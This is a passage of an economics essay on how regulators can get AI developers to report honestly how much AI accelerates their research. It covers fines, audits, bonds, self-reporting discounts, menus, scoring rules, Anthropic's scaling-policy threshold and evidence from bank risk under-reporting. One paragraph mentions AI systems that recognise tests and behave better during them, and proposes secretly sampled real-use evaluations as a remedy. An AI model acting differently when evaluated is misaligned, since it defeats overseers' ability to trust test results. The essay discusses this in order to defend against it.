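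Counting each filing as a separate violation adds little deterrence. Suppose a developer files four false quarterly reports and each one breaks all three state laws. The fines could reach $4 million in California and $10 million each in New York and Illinois. The regulators would still have to catch the developer 94% of the time to deter it if false reports could help it avoid a $400 million obligation.

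It is more useful to ask what size of obligation the existing fines can protect. Rearranging the truth-telling condition gives

D ≤ F·p·d/(1 − p·d).

If a regulator catches one lie in five, a $1 million fine deters a developer from lying to avoid an obligation that costs up to $250,000. With a $600 million fine, that limit rises to $150 million. The American fines may therefore be large enough to keep developers honest when the truth would lead to some extra paperwork or a few meetings with the regulator, but they are much too small when it would delay a release.

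It is also unclear whether the American fines would apply to a false acceleration factor. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, the firm's management of that risk, and its compliance with its own safety framework. A figure for research speed doesn't clearly fall under any of these, although a developer might use one in a risk assessment. The act also exempts statements the firm made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Illinois has a good-faith exception too (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

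Honest firms need such an exception, particularly for estimates that cannot be checked against logs. But it also lets a developer defend a wide range of figures as reasonable, so an auditor who finds a suspiciously low number may still be unable to prove a violation. This lowers the effective detection rate in the condition, which should count only the lies that lead to a penalty.

Courts may cap penalties at a lower level. Roger assumes limited penalties partly because, as Doornik observes, courts won't enforce a penalty larger than the damages. That reasoning fits contracts better than public fines. The cap would matter most if a government wrote penalties for false reports into a contract to buy AI services, because a false report may cause no measurable damage.

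### Penalties that arrive after a disaster

A regulator might hope to save money on audits by waiting for accidents to expose false reports. Suppose a developer at 2.5 has a 20% chance of a serious accident, and that an accident would certainly reveal its false report. The expected penalty seems to be 0.2 × $2,000 million = $400 million, just enough to make honest reporting worthwhile.

But if the accident also brings damage claims larger than the developer's assets, the firm is already bankrupt, so the penalty takes nothing more from it and adds no reason to tell the truth. The developer would still want to avoid the accident and might accept stronger security to do so. But it would weigh the cost of that security against the loss of its own assets, and ignore any damage to other people beyond that amount.

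The same problem weakens penalties after ordinary audits. If a developer sees a 25% chance that it will go bankrupt before the penalty is due, regardless of what it reports, the penalty deters it only three quarters as much. The regulator would then have to audit about 27% of "low" reports instead of 20%. Auditing soon after the filing therefore helps.

A firm can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose. For example, a developer with assets of $2,500 million could borrow $1,500 million against its data centres and pay the money out to shareholders. If the lenders are repaid before the regulator in bankruptcy, a $2,000 million bill would then cost the owners only $1,000 million, and the regulator would have to audit twice as often. A developer could get a similar result by moving its research into a subsidiary with few assets. Under SB 53, affiliates' revenue counts towards whether a developer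 is large, but those affiliates do not have to pay the fine.

The legislature could put fines ahead of later loans in bankruptcy, which would give lenders a reason to examine a developer's filings before they lend. But a lender that can't tell an honest developer from a dishonest one would charge both more, and a bank would find it no easier than a regulator to estimate an acceleration factor.

### Bonds, insurance and other remedies

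A regulator could require developers to deposit money in advance as a bond, which they would lose if they filed a false report. This guarantees that the money exists and that no lender can claim it first. Suppose keeping money in a bond costs a developer 5% of its value each year. A $1,600 million bond would cost even an honest developer $80 million a year. If audits were perfect, the regulator could instead audit every "low" report, for an extra $5.6 million per filing. A bond makes more sense when audits are unreliable. At a detection rate of 0.5, a $400 million bond combined with an audit of every "low" report would be just enough to deter false reports, and the bond would cost the developer $20 million a year.

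Shavell's objection to minimum asset requirements also applies to bonds. He describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but would cause only about $100,000 on average. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would keep out people who could easily pay the $100,000. In AI, a large bond would exclude smaller developers and favour the incumbents, which are rich enough that the regulator has little need for their bonds.

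Compulsory insurance would let smaller firms pay a premium instead of tying up the whole sum. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that this tends to improve safety if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but to weaken the incentive to be careful if they can't. Suppose an insurer covers the $1,600 million penalty but can't distinguish developers at 1.3 from those at 2.5, so it charges them the same premium. With one perfect audit in five, a developer at 2.5 that lies has a one-in-five chance of having to meet the $400 million obligation anyway, so lying costs it an expected $80 million, compared with $400 million for telling the truth.

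An insurer that could inspect the developer's records might do much better. It would have $1,600 million at stake, so unlike the regulator in the previous section, it would have a strong motive to keep checking. But the insurance would have to cover deliberate lies, and Shavell notes that courts may void contracts that cover conduct against public policy. Insurance seems better suited to paying the victims of accidents than to enforcing honest reports.

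Penalties can be much smaller if executives are personally liable. Suppose the executive who signs the report owns 1% of the developer, so that avoiding the obligation is worth $4 million to her. If one report in five is audited and audits always detect misreporting, a personal penalty of $16 million would deter her, because her expected loss of 0.2 × ($4 million + $16 million) would equal the $4 million gain. Her bonus and career may also depend on releasing a model before a rival does, so the penalty might have to be larger.

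A firm can undo a fine on an executive by paying her more or insuring her against it. A prison sentence is harder to offset, and chief executives in the United States can already be imprisoned for wilfully certifying false accounts. But as Becker points out, imprisonment uses up resources, while a fine only transfers money. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the executive knew the reported figure was false, which is difficult when the figure is an estimate. The threat of prison would be strongest where she had seen a different internal estimate before she signed.

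Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 to use punitive damages against risks too large for any firm to insure. A court would impose them after a smaller accident that the firm can afford, and would base them on the worse disaster that the firm had risked. Suppose a research programme has a 1% chance of a $50 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster's expected cost is $10 million. The smaller accident happens in only 1% of cases, so the court has to add $1 billion to the compensation to collect $10 million on average.

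The main difficulty is that the damages depend almost entirely on the probability of the disaster, which nobody knows. American courts might also reduce the award. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they are 20 times as large. A further problem for reporting rules is that a court could act only after an accident, so a developer would pay nothing for a lie that had not yet led to one.

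Taking away a developer's permission to deploy its models avoids the ceiling on fines. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would lose about $1.7 billion in revenue during one month off the market, although its lost profit would be smaller. The regulator wouldn't have to collect any money, and a developer with few assets could still have valuable future sales to lose.

The developer may doubt that the regulator would withdraw a model already in use, because the businesses and government offices that rely on it would press the regulator to back down. A short suspension of new releases would be easier to carry out. But neither penalty would do much to a developer that uses its best systems mainly for its own research. To deter that developer, the regulator would have to restrict internal use and find a way to check that the developer complied.

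## Obligations that depend on the report

A regulator that cannot raise penalties or improve audits can still make lying less tempting by changing D, the cost of the obligation that a "high" report triggers.

### Reports that nobody can check

Without audits, both types of developer in the standard example report "low", because both want the lighter obligation. Offering more choices doesn't help. With ten possible reports and ten obligations, every developer would still pick the report with the lightest obligation, and the regulator would learn nothing.

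Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that unverified reports can carry some information when the two sides' interests partly agree. Suppose that developers' true acceleration factors are spread evenly from 1 to 3, and that the regulator wants the strictness of each developer's security to equal that developer's factor. The developer also wants security, because it fears theft, but it always wants a strictness 0.3 lower than the regulator does. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the strictness it wants and the strictness it gets.

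Exact reports can't work here, because every developer would report 0.3 too low, the regulator would add 0.3 back, and developers would then go lower still. But two rough reports can work. The regulator applies a strictness of 1.8 after "low" and 2.8 after "high". A developer at 2.6 wants 2.3, which is halfway between them, so it is indifferent between the two reports. Developers below 2.6 prefer "low" and those above prefer "high". Each of the regulator's responses is also right on average for the developers that send that report. If developers wanted a strictness at least 0.5 below the regulator's choice, they would all send the same report, and it would carry no information.

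A regulator might therefore get usable answers without audits when it asks which developers need better security. It shouldn't expect usable answers when the answer leads to a delay, because a developer in a race wants no delay, whatever its factor.

### What a lighter obligation buys

Cutting the obligation from $400 million to $100 million lowers the audit probability the regulator needs from 20% to 100/1,700, or about 6%. The expected audit cost falls from $1.4 million to about $0.4 million per filing.

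The lighter obligation also protects less. Suppose the $400 million obligation prevents $1,000 million of expected harm from a developer at 2.5, and the $100 million version prevents half as much. With perfect audits, the lighter version is worse overall. On average, each filing saves $1 million in audits and $90 million in compliance costs but allows another $150 million of harm.

But when audits catch only 15% of false reports, the weaker $100 million obligation prevents more harm than the $400 million one. No audit rate is then high enough to deter fast developers from falsely reporting "low" to avoid the $400 million obligation. Even if the regulator audits everyone, it can impose that obligation only on the 15% it catches, which prevents $150 million of harm per fast developer. With the $100 million obligation, auditing 39% of "low" reports is enough to make every fast developer report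 honestly, which prevents $500 million of harm per fast developer.

Honest reporting depends on the obligation's cost to the developer, which a government could also reduce by paying part of it. If the government covered $300 million of the $400 million obligation, developers would need only the lighter audits and the public would keep the full protection. A developer at 1.3 still wouldn't claim to be fast, because the claim would cost it $100 million. The subsidy would cost taxpayers $90 million per filing on average.

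Pollution regulators face the same trade-off. *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* (Evans, Gilpatric and Liu, 2009) models firms that pay a tax on the emissions they report and a penalty on any further emissions that an audit finds. Audits only estimate emissions, and the estimate can be too high or too low. A firm reports emissions up to the point where the tax on one more tonne equals the penalty it can expect to avoid by reporting that tonne.

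For example, suppose the tax is $10 a tonne, the penalty is $100 a tonne, the chance of an audit is 20%, and an audit is equally likely to find anything from 50% to 150% of the true amount. The firm then reports 100% of its emissions. If the tax rises to $15, it reports 75%. The higher tax also makes firms pollute less, so the regulator has to choose between less pollution and better information.

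Evans and colleagues conclude that the tax should be lower when disclosure itself reduces the harm, as when people stop drinking from a river they know is polluted. If disclosure removed all the harm, the best tax would be zero and the regulator would hardly need to audit. If disclosure did not reduce the harm, the best policy would be to set the tax so high that no firm reported anything and to rely on fines alone.

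For AI, the obligations attached to a report should therefore depend on its purpose. A government that wants the acceleration factor so that it can prepare its own defences or revise safety standards sooner should attach very few obligations to a high figure. It can instead use the report to slow fast developers down, but then it has to accept that some of them will hide their speed.

### Discounts for firms that report themselves

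When a firm has already broken a rule, the regulator can offer it a smaller penalty for coming forward. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out in 1994 how much smaller the penalty should be. Suppose a developer has let an AI system train its successor without a required human review. The fine is $1 billion and the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out, so a developer that stays silent can expect to pay $100 million on average. If the regulator reduces the fine for confessing to slightly less than $100 million, the developer will confess.

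This barely weakens deterrence, because a developer thinking of skipping the review expects to lose about $100 million whether or not it later confesses. The regulator no longer has to investigate the firms that confess, and managers who dislike risk will prefer a certain payment to a small chance of an enormous one.

Arun Malik, writing about pollution in 1993, pointed out that the regulator audits less often but has to impose penalties more often, which takes legal work. In this example, it collects ten fines of $100 million instead of one of $1,000 million. Robert Innes added in 1999 that firms that confess can start to clean up at once. A government would probably care more about this benefit than about saving on investigations, because without the discount, nine out of ten unreviewed systems would stay in use.

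The discount for confessing must end before an audit begins. If a developer could still confess after that, it would stay silent unless audited, face a 10% chance of paying $100 million, and expect to lose only $10 million.

A high acceleration factor isn't an offence, so such a discount would naturally apply to false filings. A developer that reported 1.3 last quarter could correct the figure to 2.5, meet the obligation and escape the fine. In the standard example, where one "low" report in five faces a perfect audit, meeting the obligation is the most the regulator can ask, because leaving the figure uncorrected for another quarter would also cost the developer an expected $400 million. If the statutory fine were $1 million, a discount on it would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

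### Menus from which firms sort themselves

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed in 1986 how a regulator can learn about a firm from its choice of contract. In their model, the regulator sees a project's final cost but doesn't know whether a low cost came from good technology or hard work. It offers the firm several contracts. Some pay a generous fee but make the firm bear most of any overspending, while others pay a smaller fee and reimburse most of the cost. An efficient firm picks the first kind because it expects to keep its savings, and an inefficient firm picks the second. To get this information, the regulator has to let the efficient firm earn extra profit.

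A menu for AI developers could include a waiting period before they may use a new model for research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that Dario Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

Waiting should cost more for a developer that relies more on AI. Suppose each week of waiting costs $60 million for a developer at 2.5 but only $10 million for one at 1.3. The regulator lets each developer choose between a seven-week wait and the $400 million obligation. The fast developer takes the obligation because waiting would cost it $420 million, while the slow one waits because that costs it only $70 million. The regulator can then infer each developer's type from its choice, without an audit.

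This works only if the types differ in their costs. Write W(t) for what the wait costs type t and M(t) for what the obligation costs it. The slow developer must prefer the wait and the fast one the obligation, so

W(1.3) − M(1.3) ≤ 0 ≤ W(2.5) − M(2.5).

The menu separates the two developers only if waiting, relative to the obligation, is a greater burden for the fast developer than for the slow one. If a week of waiting cost both developers $60 million, both would make the same choice. A menu of plain fees can't separate them either, because any given fee costs both the same amount.

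The menu also costs an average of $49 million per filing, compared with $1.4 million for perfect audits, and it makes slow developers wait seven weeks though they have done nothing wrong. I would consider it only if audits were too unreliable to deter lying. Even then, a developer's choice reveals how much waiting hurts it, which may differ from its acceleration factor. For example, a fast developer that is short of chips might not mind waiting.

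### A limit with an audited exception

Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study a principal that can neither pay nor fine the agent. The agent knows how much spending is justified but always wants to spend more than the principal would like. Company headquarters have this problem with division managers, as voters do with governments. The principal can learn how much spending is justified through a perfect but costly audit.

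If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may choose any amount up to the threshold without giving reasons. An agent that needs more can ask for an audit, and then gets the amount the principal considers right. The best rule never audits everyone, however cheap audits are.

An AI regulator could apply this to the share of computing power that a developer gives to AI systems doing research on their own. The developer's private information would be the largest share it can supervise safely. Suppose this safe share is equally likely to fall anywhere from 10% to 50%, developers always want ten percentage points more, and losses grow with the square of the gap, as before. Without audits, the best single limit is 40%.

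Now the regulator adds the exception. A developer with a safe share of 45% wants 55%. It gets 40% under the limit and would get 45% after an audit, so it asks for one. A developer with a safe share of 35% wants 45%. It would get only 35% after an audit, so it doesn't ask and stays at 40%. Only developers with a safe share above 40%, a quarter of the total, ask for an audit. Because these developers can now ask for an audit, the regulator can also tighten the limit for everyone else.

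Halac and Yared find that when audits cost more, it can be better to audit only the middle of the range and leave the top alone. But to stop developers in the middle from claiming to be at the top, the regulator would have to knowingly approve too much for anyone making the top claim, with an allowance so excessive that those in the middle wouldn't want it. A regulator that can't commit to this should use the threshold with an escape clause whenever it audits at all. Few regulators can make that commitment credible, which is a good argument for the simpler rule.

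The same idea helps when fines are as small as those in current American law. In the standard example, the regulator could impose the $400 million obligation on every developer and exempt any that asks for an audit and passes. Every developer at 1.3 would ask, so audits would cost $7 million per filing. But if audits were perfect, the rule would need no fine, because a developer at 2.5 would gain nothing by asking. If audits caught 95% of false claims, a fee of $20 million per audit would be enough to deter that developer. If they caught 50%, the fee would have to be $200 million, and honest slow developers would have to pay it too.

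### Penalties that wait for the outcome

A regulator can sometimes check a report without an audit by waiting to see what happens. Suppose a developer must state the probability q that an independent index of AI capabilities will double its rate of growth over the next year. A year later, the regulator charges it λ(q − y)², where y is 1 if the doubling happened and 0 if it didn't, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A developer that believes the probability is 0.8 expects to pay

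λ[(q − 0.8)² + 0.16],

which is lowest at q = 0.8. Penalties with this property are called proper scoring rules, and weather forecasters have used them since the 1950s.

Once the forecast triggers an obligation, the rule no longer leads the developer to report its true estimate. Suppose that estimate is 0.8 and the obligation costs $400 million times the reported probability q. The developer's best report is then 0.8 − 200/λ, where λ scales the penalty for inaccuracy and is in millions of dollars. It reports 0.675 when λ is $1,600 million and 0.75 when λ is $4,000 million. The developer always underreports somewhat, because the money saved is proportional to the understatement and the added penalty is proportional to its square, so a small enough understatement saves more than it adds in penalties.

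A sudden threshold makes this worse, so scoring rules are better suited to obligations that rise gradually. If the whole $400 million obligation applies from q = 0.5 upwards, a developer at 0.8 will report honestly only if λ is at least $4.4 billion. A developer at 0.55 can escape the obligation by understating its risk by slightly more than 0.05, so λ would have to be $160 billion.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proves a similar result for companies that deploy AI systems. The company declares how often its system will face each kind of situation, and an auditor tests the system on that declared mixture. This tempts the company to declare mostly easy situations. Some outside party, such as a cloud platform, later sees the real mixture, and the company pays a quadratic penalty for the difference. If V is the value of passing, the distance between the declared and real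 mixtures is at most √(V/λ). A bigger penalty shrinks the lie, but under mild conditions no finite penalty removes it.

In deVadoss's simulations of 500 invented cases, telling the truth was the company's best choice in only 2% of cases without a penalty, but in 88% when the penalty λ was ten times the value of passing. That penalty also reduced the chance that a system that should have failed would pass, from 46% to 0.2%. None of this evidence comes from real companies or AI systems.

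deVadoss also considers systems that recognise a test and behave better during it. The remedy is to pick the test cases secretly from real use and judge them afterwards. An auditor could similarly draw a secret sample of a developer's research tasks to check what share of them AI led. Somebody independent would have to judge the sample, since a developer that controlled the judging could corrupt it.

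A regulator can't check an acceleration factor against a later outcome, so it would have to score forecasts of things it can eventually observe, such as test results, staff numbers or the division of computing power. But developers can influence these outcomes. A developer that forecast slow progress, for example, could make the forecast come true by holding back its best model.

### Licences that only compliant firms want

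Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator can make every non-compliant provider stay out of the market and every compliant one enter. A provider pays a fee and picks a licence, which caps its earnings based on how its system performs in tests. Suppose the rule requires a failure rate below 5%, the fee is $9.5 million, and the provider may earn $10 million if its system passes one random test and nothing if it fails. A provider that knows its failure rate is 2% expects to earn $9.8 million, so it enters. At 8%, it would expect $9.2 million, which is less than the fee, so it stays out.

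Singh and colleagues prove that such a mechanism exists exactly when the set of non-compliant test results is closed and convex. Convexity means that a random mixture of two non-compliant systems must also count as non-compliant. (Closed means, roughly, that the borderline counts as non-compliant too.)

Checklists often break this condition. Suppose a system is non-compliant if its error rate is 10% or more for either type A or type B. One model makes 12% type A errors and no type B errors, and another does the reverse. Both are non-compliant, but a provider that switches between them at random with equal probability makes 6% of each error and complies without improving either model. Its expected earnings under any licence are the average of what the two models would earn. So a licence that keeps both models out also keeps out the mixture, along with any honest provider whose single model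 makes 6% of each error.

The regulator can restore convexity by banning all such mixtures, but this also excludes some compliant providers. A single limit on an average, such as average research speed, avoids this problem, which is one reason to prefer it to a list of separate tests.

The theorem assumes that providers know how their systems will perform and care about expected profit, and that the regulator can observe the test results and limit what providers earn. Singh and colleagues restrict the theorem to evidence that a regulator can get from outside, and regard rules about a model's internal properties as unenforceable in this setting. An acceleration factor, by contrast, is internal to the company. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research also has no sales of that model for a licence to limit.

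### Anthropic's doubling threshold

The most detailed existing rule that attaches consequences to an acceleration factor is in a developer's policy for itself, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. The company can meet the policy's threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.

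The other is "dramatic acceleration". For this, the company must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". Progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering" rather than to more staff or chips, and it must seem likely that the trend would bring even greater acceleration if it continued.

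An expectation of the doubling is enough, so the doubling need not have lasted for any set time or even have happened yet. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic relied on its expectations when it told the US securities regulator in November that it had met the threshold.

Doubling progress is harder than doubling the output of researchers. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which a company triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If AI doubled only the progress in algorithms, the gain would be 3 × 9 = 27-fold, which equals a year and a half of progress at the old rate.

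Anthropic has changed this test during 2026. Version 3.0, from February, referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained that readers could have taken this to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, so it rewrote the definition in April to rule out that reading. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared progress only with the rate expected without AI, and it was enough that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration. By July, Anthropic had added the comparison with the fastest observed rate and changed "could" to "seems likely to".

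Both changes make the threshold harder to meet. If the company expected 10 points of progress a year without AI but had once sustained 14, the April test would require 20 points and the July test 28. The added comparison has a reasonable purpose, since nobody can observe what the rate would be without AI, while the earlier rate is on record. But a regulated firm would normally have to persuade somebody else before making such a change.

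The consequences of crossing the threshold are fairly mild. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and get better at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards. It also plans to publish its progress in risk reports, with at least one outside reviewer. The policy recommends much tougher measures for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers and controls that bind even the chief executive, but Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following them on its own.

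Anthropic must delay development and deployment only if it has or is about to have a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In the standard example's terms, D is small for a company that isn't clearly ahead. Anthropic had already launched its security research projects by April, so admitting that it had crossed the threshold would add little to its costs. Because the admission would require so little more of the company, it is easier to make honestly but also gives the public less protection.

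Anthropic itself judges whether it has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its risks are small compared with those other developers already create, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't overrule the decision. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

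Under its own framework, a developer sets the threshold, measures itself against it and chooses the response, so it is both principal and agent. A regulator's rule would separate these roles. California's ban on false statements about compliance with a developer's own framework adds a little outside enforcement, but the developer still writes the framework.

ARI's blueprint would go further and require developers to carry out the responses they had promised. That would make existing promises more reliable, but it would also make promises more burdensome to make. A developer that expected the government to enforce its thresholds could set them higher, word them more vaguely or attach weaker responses to them, all without misreporting any figures. To prevent this, the regulator would have to write its own minimum threshold and response.

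## When every firm shades its figures: theory and the evidence from banks

In most of the calculations so far, the developer loses nothing by filing a false report unless an auditor catches it. But shading a report usually takes work. A developer that wants to report a lower acceleration factor might have to redesign its staff survey, keep a second set of productivity figures, or pay people to sign off experiments that AI systems could have run alone. The further the report is from the truth, the more work it takes. Economists call this costly state falsification. In these models, nearly all firms do best by shading a little rather than reporting honestly or lying outright.

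### Shading that fools nobody

Suppose a regulator's demands grow with its estimate of a developer's acceleration factor, so that the developer gains b for each unit by which the estimate falls. Shading the report by s costs the developer (k/2)s². It goes on shading until a little more would cost as much as it gains. That happens when k·s = b, so

s = b/k.

If b = $100 million and k = $500 million, every developer shades by 0.2. A developer at 2.5 reports 2.3, and a developer at 1.3 reports 1.1. A regulator that knows b and k adds 0.2 back to each report and gets the true factor, so the shading does not mislead it. Each developer has still spent $250 million × 0.2² = $10 million on shading.

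A developer can't avoid this by reporting honestly, because the regulator would still add 0.2 to its report and mistake a developer at 2.5 for one at 2.7. The developer would save $10 million on distortion but lose $20 million through heavier obligations.

The waste is b²/(2k) per developer. Doubling b would quadruple it to $40 million, while doubling k would halve it to $5 million. A regulator that requires fixed methods and signed workings can therefore save firms money by making their figures harder to distort, even if it learns nothing extra.

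The formula assumes that acceleration factors have no upper or lower limit. Navin Kartik's 2009 model of lying costs covers the case where they do. People in his model want to look high, whereas developers want to look low, so his pattern applies here in reverse. A developer at the upper limit has no reason to shade its figure, because the regulator can't think any worse of it. If the reporting form accepts nothing below 1, a developer at 1.1 can't shade by 0.2, and the slowest developers all report 1. This is tolerable for a safety regulator, because the developers it can't tell apart are the ones that worry it least.

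### When the regulator doesn't know who gains most

Adding back 0.2 works only if the regulator knows how much each firm gains from a lower estimate. A developer with a release planned for next month might gain $150 million per unit, and one with nothing planned might gain $50 million. If k is still $500 million, the first shades its estimate by 0.3 and the second by 0.1.

A regulator that can't see these plans and receives a report of 2.0 doesn't know whether the true factor is 2.3 or 2.1. If both are equally likely, its best estimate is 2.2, which is wrong by 0.1 either way. The developer whose true factor is 2.3 then bears a lighter obligation than it should, and the other bears a heavier one.

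Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia analysed this problem in 2000 for managers who report earnings to the stock market. Investors don't know how badly a manager wants a higher share price, so they learn less from reported earnings and react less to them. The weaker reaction gives managers less reason to distort their reports.

The same reasoning applies to a regulator. Let β be the amount by which its estimate rises when a report rises by one. A developer now shades by β·b/k. Suppose true factors and incentives are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σₜ and σ_b. The regulator's best choice of β then satisfies

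β = σₜ² / (σₜ² + β²σ_b²/k²).

If σₜ = 0.5 and b averages $100 million with a standard deviation of $200 million, the equation gives β ≈ 0.74. The spread in b is wide enough to include some developers that would rather look fast, perhaps because they are raising money. Reading the report reduces the standard deviation of the regulator's uncertainty from 0.5 to about 0.25. If the regulator knew b, the report would leave no uncertainty. A better correction can't reduce the remaining uncertainty, because the regulator has already made the best possible use of the report. Making falsification twice as expensive would reduce it to about 0.17.

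### Why the revelation principle doesn't restore honesty

According to the revelation principle, a regulator can replace any scheme with one in which the firm does best by reporting truthfully. This no longer holds when the firm bears the cost of falsifying its reports.

Suppose there are no audits, the obligation costs $400 million, and a developer can report a false figure only by distorting its records, which costs (k/2)s² as above. If the regulator exempts every developer whose records show 1.3, a developer at 2.5 has to distort its records by 1.2 to qualify. This costs 250 × 1.2² = $360 million, which is less than the obligation, so the developer distorts its records.

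Now suppose the regulator exempts only developers whose records show 1.23 or less. Shading its records to that level would cost the fast developer $403 million, so it accepts the obligation instead. The slow developer, at 1.3, shades by 0.07 at a cost of about $1.2 million and gets the exemption it deserves. The regulator has treated both developers correctly without an audit, but only by inducing the slow one to falsify its records.

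In the usual proof, the regulator would ask the slow developer for its true figure and promise to treat 1.3 as it used to treat 1.23. But the fast developer would then need to reach only 1.3, which again costs $360 million, and the scheme would fail. To get honest records from both, the regulator would have to cut the obligation to $360 million or less.

A broader version of the principle, which Roger Myerson published in 1982, still holds. In this version, the firm tells the regulator its type in confidence, and the regulator tells the firm how far to falsify its records, so the records may remain inaccurate.

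Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, work out the best contract that leaves no motive to falsify. One party insures another, whose income is risky and who can misstate it at a cost. For a broad class of falsification costs, the contract's terms do not depend on the reported income when that income is low. Above a certain point, the terms vary with the report, but by less than a dollar for each dollar reported.

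An obligation with this shape would be flat for low acceleration factors and rise gently for higher ones. But a gentle slope removes all shading only if even a tiny lie has a real cost. Under the (k/2)s² formula, a tiny lie costs almost nothing, so any slope leads to some shading.

Giovanni Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare extended the analysis to a general principal and agent in 1995. Bougheas and Worrall (2001), in *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies*, apply it to a firm whose costs the regulator reimburses. The regulator sees the total cost but can't tell how much of it is padding. It could stop the padding only by leaving firms with low true costs more profit than it wants to pay for. The best contract therefore allows some padding, and firms with high true costs pad more.

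Bougheas and Worrall conclude that if a contract allowed for padding, proof that a firm padded its costs doesn't by itself prove that the firm broke the contract. An AI regulator that built its rule around expected shading would have the same problem in court, because the developer whose true figure was 1.3 and who reported 1.23 did what the rule induced it to do.

They also describe a 1984 audit in which the Pentagon's inspector-general found inflated charges for spare parts and tools in over a third of cases, but the overpricing came to only 6% of the equipment's value. These models predict roughly this pattern of widespread but small distortions.

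The regulator and the firm can disagree about whether to eliminate falsification. In *Test Design Under Falsification*, Skreta and Perez-Richet study tests whose inputs an agent can secretly falsify. The best test for the person relying on the result can involve falsification at a large cost to the agent. A test immune to falsification leaves the agent better off, so developers might prefer a reporting rule that nobody can game, even if the regulator learns less from it.

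### Trading losses beyond the reported risk

Banks offer the closest real test of these models. A bank must fund part of its business with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. International standards, which supervisors negotiate in Basel, require more capital for riskier assets, and large banks may use their own models to estimate the risk. A bank that reports less risk can therefore hold less capital, and banks generally regard capital as expensive.

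A bank reports the value at risk of its trading business, usually the daily loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A bank with an accurate model should exceed this figure about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days, however much risk it takes. A bank that keeps exceeding its figure has a poor model or has understated its risk.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, covering 2002 to 2013. Losses exceeded the banks' reported risk figure an average of 0.09 times a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 times in the crisis years of 2007–2009, and 0.15 times afterwards. The average for the whole period was 0.54, which would not by itself suggest under-reporting.

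The main result is that when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its reported risk figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter. The estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them at once. The link was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, so the reports were least reliable when supervisors most needed them.

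Some banks may have lost capital and had bad models at the same time because they were unprepared for the crisis. Begley and colleagues test this explanation using the rule that moves a bank from the "green" zone to the "yellow" zone when its losses exceed its reported figure five times in a year. The yellow zone brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank just past the line has already incurred much of the penalty, so it has less to lose from understating its risk again. In the next quarter, losses exceeded the reported figure almost five times as often at banks just past the line as at banks just below it. Model quality seems unlikely to change suddenly at exactly that point, although with only 16 banks, few observations can lie close to the line.

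The penalty helps to explain why banks would take the risk. A bank's capital charge is its reported value at risk times a multiplier, which Begley and colleagues give as 3.00 for up to four breaches in a year, 3.40 for five, and 4.00 for ten or more. If trading results are normally distributed, a bank that understates its risk by 12% can expect about five breaches in 250 trading days, and one that understates it by 25% can expect about ten. The first bank's charge is 0.88 × 3.40 ≈ 3.0 times its true value at risk, and the second's is 0.75 × 4.00 = 3.0 times, about the same as for a bank that reports accurately and has no more than four breaches.

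An honest bank also pays 3.0 times its true value at risk. The higher multiplier therefore brings an under-reporting bank's later charges up to the correct level, but doesn't recover what the bank saved before the breaches built up. Apart from the extra scrutiny, F in the truth-telling condition is close to zero. A bank that badly needs capital this quarter can lower its charge now by under-reporting and return to the correct charge later.

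### What different banks reported about the same borrower

Loans allow a more direct comparison, because several banks often lend to the same company and each has to estimate the probability that it will default within a year. In principle, their estimates should be close.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) uses American regulatory data to compare banks' risk estimates for large loans they had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower risk on the same loans. An earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. It found that a bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported default probabilities that were 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the median estimate of 0.70%.

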